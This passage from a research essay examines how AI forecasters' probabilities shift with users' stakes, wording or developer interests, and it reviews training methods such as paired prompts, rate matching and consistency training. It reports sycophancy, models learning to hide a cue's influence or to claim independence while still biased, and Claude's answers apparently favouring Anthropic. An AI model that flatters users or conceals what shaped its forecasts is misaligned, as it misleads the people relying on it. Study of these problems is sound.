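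Some companies bet money on their systems' forecasts. FutureSearch bets on Kalshi, a prediction market, when its AI disagrees with the price, and its initial $100,000 grew by 6% between June and September. The company has an incentive to forecast accurately before it bets, but once it has bet, it benefits from one particular outcome. A simple way to test whether the bet affects the forecasts would be to ask the system about the same event with and without a note about the company's position, but the reports on these tournaments include no such test.

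### Underestimates of AI progress

According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. The blog's list of misses includes a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize.

A forecaster can make this error and still win tournaments. If 5% of the questions are about AI and the forecaster's probabilities on those are 20 percentage points too low, the average Brier score worsens by only 0.002, and rivals who make the same error are penalized equally.

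Some of the experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten doubt that the forecasters' misses need a special explanation. Well-calibrated forecasters are sometimes wrong, and results in AI tend to be correlated. If ten independent events each have a 20% chance, the chance that all ten happen is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on whether the next generation of models is unusually good, that chance could be as high as 20%. A long list of misses may therefore reflect a single piece of bad luck. If so, future forecasts should be too high about as often as too low.

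Correlation explains many misses in one year better than it explains misses in successive years. Forecasters can raise their estimates after each surprise, so the next surprise should be equally likely in either direction. The chance of four underestimates in a row would then be one in 16. That is not very unlikely, particularly since people singled out AI after noticing the streak. Some of the many fields in which people make forecasts will have a streak by luck.

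The rival explanation is that the usual method of good forecasters fails here. They start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust a little for present circumstances, which works well when the future resembles the past. Suppose a measure of AI ability rises from 10 to 20 in a year, and a forecaster expects another increase of 10. If the measure doubles every year, it reaches 40 instead of 30. The forecaster learns from this and expects an increase of 20 the next year, but that prediction of 60 is still too low because the measure reaches 80.

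If this explanation is right, outcome training could make the error worse. A model trained mainly on elections, prices and court cases would score well by relying on past frequencies, and it might do the same on questions about AI. Training on enough resolved questions about AI could correct this, but only while AI progress kept following the same pattern.

Neither explanation involves a motive, and there is no evidence that the underestimates are motivated. Forecasters who fear AI may hope that it advances slowly, and those with a reputation to protect may avoid predictions that sound like hype. These motives could explain why the errors are consistently in one direction, but so could bad luck or a faulty method. Testing for a motive would require paired prompts with different stakes. The AGI Tweet experiment used paired prompts about AI progress, but it varied only the company mentioned.

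Prompting doesn't easily correct this. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that if someone tells an AI forecaster to assume that the people who expect very fast progress are right, it raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what the assumption implies for each one.

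## Training changes that target stakes and wording directly

Betley and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning may struggle to remove this kind of bias because many of the affected questions have no single correct answer and one rollout is not enough to measure the bias.

Resolved questions weaken the first reason because a proper score can use the outcome in place of a correct answer. The second reason still applies to any reward that scores each answer separately.

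Even so, separate scores can penalize a bias that no single answer reveals. Suppose the trainer asks about the same company twice, once for a user who hopes it will survive and once for a user who hopes it will fail. Let a and b be the two forecasts, m their average, and y the outcome. Then

(a − y)² + (b − y)² = 2(m − y)² + ½(a − b)².

The left side is the sum of two ordinary Brier scores. The right side contains a penalty for the difference between the two users' forecasts. If the forecasts are 60% and 40%, that penalty is 0.02 whether or not the company survives. The reward can therefore work against the bias if the training prompts contain stakes and the forecasts vary between rollouts. If every rollout gives the investor 60%, GRPO has no better forecast to reinforce.

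Betley and colleagues suggest training models to answer accurately however a question is framed. They doubt the effect would carry over from questions with checkable answers to questions without them.

### Random stakes and reversed wordings

The simplest change is to add randomly chosen stakes to resolved questions and keep the Brier score as the reward. The trainer can also reverse some questions and ask whether the company will fail. The formula above still applies if b is 100% minus the forecast of failure.

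Putting both users' prompts in the same update helps. If the company survives, the Brier score pulls the forecast of 60% up by 0.8 and the forecast of 40% up by 1.2. If it fails, the pulls are −1.2 and −0.8. Either way, the first pull is 0.4 lower than the second, so the outcome adds no noise to the part of the update that narrows the gap. Sampling the rollouts still adds some noise.

This change needs no new outcomes, but combining three kinds of stake with two wordings would take six times as many rollouts per question. American football would be a good first trial because a trainer could use the past win rates from Singh and colleagues' experiment as the target for prompts from fans of either team.

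None of the forecasting experiments described earlier used such prompts, so the closest evidence comes from exam questions. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added claims to the questions, for example that 90% of people choose a certain answer. The claims were right half the time, so following them brought no advantage. Rewarding only correct answers had almost no effect. When the researchers added a reward for resisting wrong claims, Qwen3-4B kept its answer despite a wrong claim in 80.0% of cases, up from 63.6%.

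The failure of the simpler reward is a reason for caution, but forecasts may not have the same problem, because the Brier score changes even when a claim shifts the forecast by one percentage point. A reward for correctness changes only when the claim flips the model's answer.

The added reward would be risky for forecasts because it can create a bias of its own. When the claim is wrong, a correct answer earns a bonus of γ₁ and following the claim costs γ₁. When the claim is right, a wrong answer costs γ₂. Suppose there are two options, and the claimed one has a probability q of being right. Choosing it then earns the higher expected reward only if

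q(1 + γ₂) > (1 − q)(1 + 2γ₁).

The threshold is 50% only if γ₂ is twice γ₁. If both were 0.5, the model would do best to reject any claimed answer with less than a 57% chance of being right. A forecaster trained this way might be biased against the outcomes its users hope for.

### A penalty for different answers

A trainer could instead penalize the gap between paired prompts directly. For each pair, the quantity to minimize would be

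½[(a − y)² + (b − y)²] + λ(a − b)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Brier scores already contain ¼(a − b)², so λ = 1 makes the total penalty on the gap five times as large.

The penalty alone does not train a model to forecast well. A model that always answers 50% has a penalty of zero, because it gives every user the same forecast and its probabilities of survival and failure add up to 100%. Only the outcome score rewards the model for distinguishing strong companies from weak ones.

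Because the penalty does not depend on outcomes, a trainer can also apply it to unresolved questions, such as whether the AI bubble will burst within five years. The batch would still need resolved questions to keep the forecasts informative.

The main drawback is that the penalty shrinks justified differences too. If the true probabilities for two users' companies differ by D, the best gap between the forecasts is

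D ÷ (1 + 4λ).

With λ = 1, the penalty shrinks a justified difference of five points to one. It shrinks flattery by the same factor, so if raters create a ten-point gap by rewarding the model for telling both users what they hope to hear, that gap falls to two. Multiplying the Brier score by five would reduce the flattery just as much and preserve the justified difference, but it would also weaken everything else the raters reward.

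The best evidence on forecasts concerns wording. Yuan and colleagues' training with an inconsistency penalty improved both coherence and accuracy. Targeting the difference between wordings matters because other fixes can miss it. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) found that existing prompts for reducing stereotypes lowered the average bias across wordings but often left the difference between them. Their own method, which prompts the model to consider the opposite wording and revise its answer, cut that difference by 92% on one benchmark.

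For stakes, the nearest test again uses multiple-choice questions. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sampled 128 answers to each question with a misleading cue and 128 without it. Their reward for an answer to the cued prompt is

−(p − p₀)(T − p),

where p is the share of answers that choose the cued option when the cue is present, p₀ is the share without it, and T is 1 if this answer chooses that option and 0 otherwise. If the shares are 40% and 5%, an answer that follows the cue gets −0.21 and any other answer gets +0.14. The reward for one answer therefore depends on all the others, which avoids the problem of single rollouts.

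The method, called rate matching, reduced the influence of cues after training on only 64 questions, though the training took about 16,000 rollouts. A version for forecasts could replace the two shares with average probabilities. Imran and colleagues instead propose matching how often each possible value occurs. Their extension would treat 60% and 90% simply as two different answers, although 60% is much closer to a neutral forecast of 50%.

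### Teaching the model its own neutral answer

*Consistency training* does not require known outcomes. The model answers a neutral prompt, then is trained to respond the same way when the prompt contains a cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested this on questions where the user favours a wrong answer (*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, 2025). One version, from earlier work by Chua and colleagues, trains the model to reproduce the words of its neutral answer. Another trains it to reproduce its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing the neutral prompt.

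Both versions reduced sycophancy in Google's Gemma models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the activation method, the smallest Gemma model avoided the user's wrong answer 64% of the time, up from about half. Training models to reproduce the words did not reduce their accuracy on ordinary questions.

Yamin and colleagues weakened the effect of stakes on stated probabilities in a similar way, but they did not train forecasters on resolved questions.

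Consistency training also copies any error in the neutral answer. If a company has a 40% chance of survival and the model tells a neutral user 50%, the model learns to tell the investor 50% as well. The two forecasts then agree, but both are ten points too high. Irpan and colleagues accept that their method assumes good behaviour on the neutral prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani applied such methods to models that were already sycophantic and made them more so. Forecasting models would therefore need outcome training before or alongside consistency training.

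Training models to reproduce their neutral answers can also lead them to conceal a cue's influence. Imran and colleagues found that models trained this way mentioned the cue less often, even when it had apparently changed their answer. The neutral text never mentions a cue, so the training discourages mentioning one. Rate matching largely avoided this because its reward depends only on the final choice. To encourage disclosure, Betley and colleagues point to a method by Hase and Potts that rewards a model for reasoning that helps another model predict its answers to altered prompts.

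### The risk of ignoring evidence

*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) measured this risk using problems with known correct probabilities. A user disagrees with the model, and the prompt states how reliable the user is, so the same disagreement can be either evidence or mere pressure. After training only to resist pressure, Qwen2.5-7B resisted all of it, even in unfamiliar phrasings. But it updated correctly on real evidence only 1% of the time, compared with 88% for the untrained model in the main test. Training produced both resistance to pressure and correct updating only when the examples explicitly covered both.

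Milder training also fails to teach models which hints to follow. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four methods, including rate matching, on two small models. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. About 80% of the hints in training were wrong, which could explain this, but basing one method's training answers on whether the hint was right mostly weakened the training.

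Wang and colleagues had more success training on a balanced mix of right and wrong claims. When a claim pointed to the right answer, their model kept its original choice in 89.7% of cases, about as often as before training. A version trained only on wrong claims kept its choice in 71.2% of cases, down from 90.4%.

Ignoring a user's stake may barely reduce a forecaster's accuracy, but the greater danger is that the model also ignores useful facts mentioned alongside it. For example, an investor might write that her savings are in a company and that its largest customer has just left. Training should therefore include prompts that mention a stake alone and prompts that mention one alongside useful facts, so that the outcome score rewards the model for using the facts.

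Yang and Yeung also tried a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. They ran a second copy of the prompt with the pressure removed and used the model's internal state from that run to correct its answer. The method achieved both aims perfectly on their main test, but someone has to decide what to remove from the prompt, which is difficult when the stake and the evidence are in the same sentence.

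### The risk of learning only the trained phrases

A model trained to ignore "I have invested my savings" might still respond to "my brother works there". Even a hint's position made a large difference in tests by Gupta and colleagues, who always put the hint before the question in training. All four methods removed at least 80% of the hint's effect when it also came first in testing, but the two that act on the model's internal processing removed only 14% to 28% when it came after the answer options. The methods also removed less of the effect of unfamiliar kinds of hint, although rate matching transferred better than the others.

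When Gupta and colleagues trained one method with hints in four places in the prompt, it began to work on hints at the end. But on Llama 3.1 8B, its effect on hints at the beginning fell by half.

Transfer also depends on how similar the new cue is to the one used in training. Wang and colleagues trained a model only on claims about what most people choose. After training, the model kept its answer in 79.7% of cases with irrelevant distractions, up from 40.6%, but in only 72.9% of cases with false claims of expert support, up from 68.5%. Training did not reduce the model's sensitivity to the order of the options, and they did not test framing effects. Random stakes alone are therefore unlikely to make a model consistent about survival and failure.

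Models can also learn to sound unbiased. Wang and colleagues trained one version of a model to copy examples of independent reasoning. In a sample of 50 answers, 89% contained statements about thinking independently, but only 12% used relevant knowledge. A forecaster trained this way might tell an investor that her savings did not affect its estimate, yet still add the extra ten points.

A trainer should test the model on kinds of stake that were left out of training, not just on new sentences about the same kinds. For example, training could cover investments and bets, while the test covers a relative's illness and the model developer's profits.

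### Calibration by desirability

A trainer could also label each resolved question by whether the user would welcome the event, and require calibration separately for welcome and unwelcome events. The trainer would group the forecasts in each category into ranges and, for each range, penalize the squared gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. Like rate matching, this reward depends on many answers at once.

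This approach lets the model give investors and other users different forecasts on average, so it preserves evidence that a penalty on paired prompts would suppress. Researchers would still need paired prompts to find shifts on individual questions.

Outcomes are hard to label as welcome or unwelcome because people disagree about them. Voters may be evenly split over which election result they want, for example. Labels based on the user's stake avoid this problem, but few training prompts mention a stake. Training on labels based on majority opinion would correct only a bias towards outcomes that most people like.

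The method also needs a lot of data. For forecasts near 50%, reducing the margin of error to five percentage points takes about 380 resolved questions. Splitting the data into two groups and ten forecast ranges could bring the total close to 7,700. Turtel and colleagues' automatically generated set is large enough, but *AlphaBet*, with 1,028 events, is too small.

None of the forecasting experiments described earlier trained models this way. The supporting evidence is the general theory of multicalibration and the tests by Liu and colleagues on income and court data.

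### The order of training

Developers could undo any of these changes by training on human preferences afterwards. While the reward includes the Brier score, the score limits how far a small incentive to please can move a forecast. If a later stage rewards only approval, the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model is all that limits flattery.

Gupta and colleagues provide partial evidence by training their models on harmless instructions for another 125 steps after consistency training. The Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the original model also became more responsive to hints during this training, and after the researchers subtracted that increase, the remaining loss was within random variation. The additional training was not preference training, which might have a stronger effect because it can reward agreement with the user.

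A bias could also return after consistency training. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), Gupta and colleagues traced the influence of hints to a few components that already exist before post-training. Consistency training left these components in use, and resetting them to their state without the hint corrected between 60% and 91% of the remaining errors. Later training might therefore restore the bias just by strengthening these components.

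A bias towards the developer could return in a similar way if it comes from general post-training. Betley and colleagues note that Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that discusses the company's mission and commercial success, while OpenAI's guidelines rule out treating revenue as a separate goal. They suggest this difference might help explain why Claude's answers favour Anthropic. They haven't tested this, and Anthropic also writes in the constitution that Claude should not privilege the company's interests when helping users.

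Most of the forecasters described earlier were trained on outcomes last, after general post-training. A developer of a general assistant may not want that order, because training on forecasts at the end could disturb other behaviour. The developer could instead mix resolved questions that mention stakes into preference training, so that both rewards apply together. The developer could also hide the stated probability from raters, so that they judge the explanation without rewarding a more welcome number. However, an encouraging explanation could still earn a better rating, and the model's probability might shift to match it.

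Whatever the order of the training stages, developers need to run the paired prompts on the model they release, because a test before the last stage cannot detect a bias that the last stage brings back.
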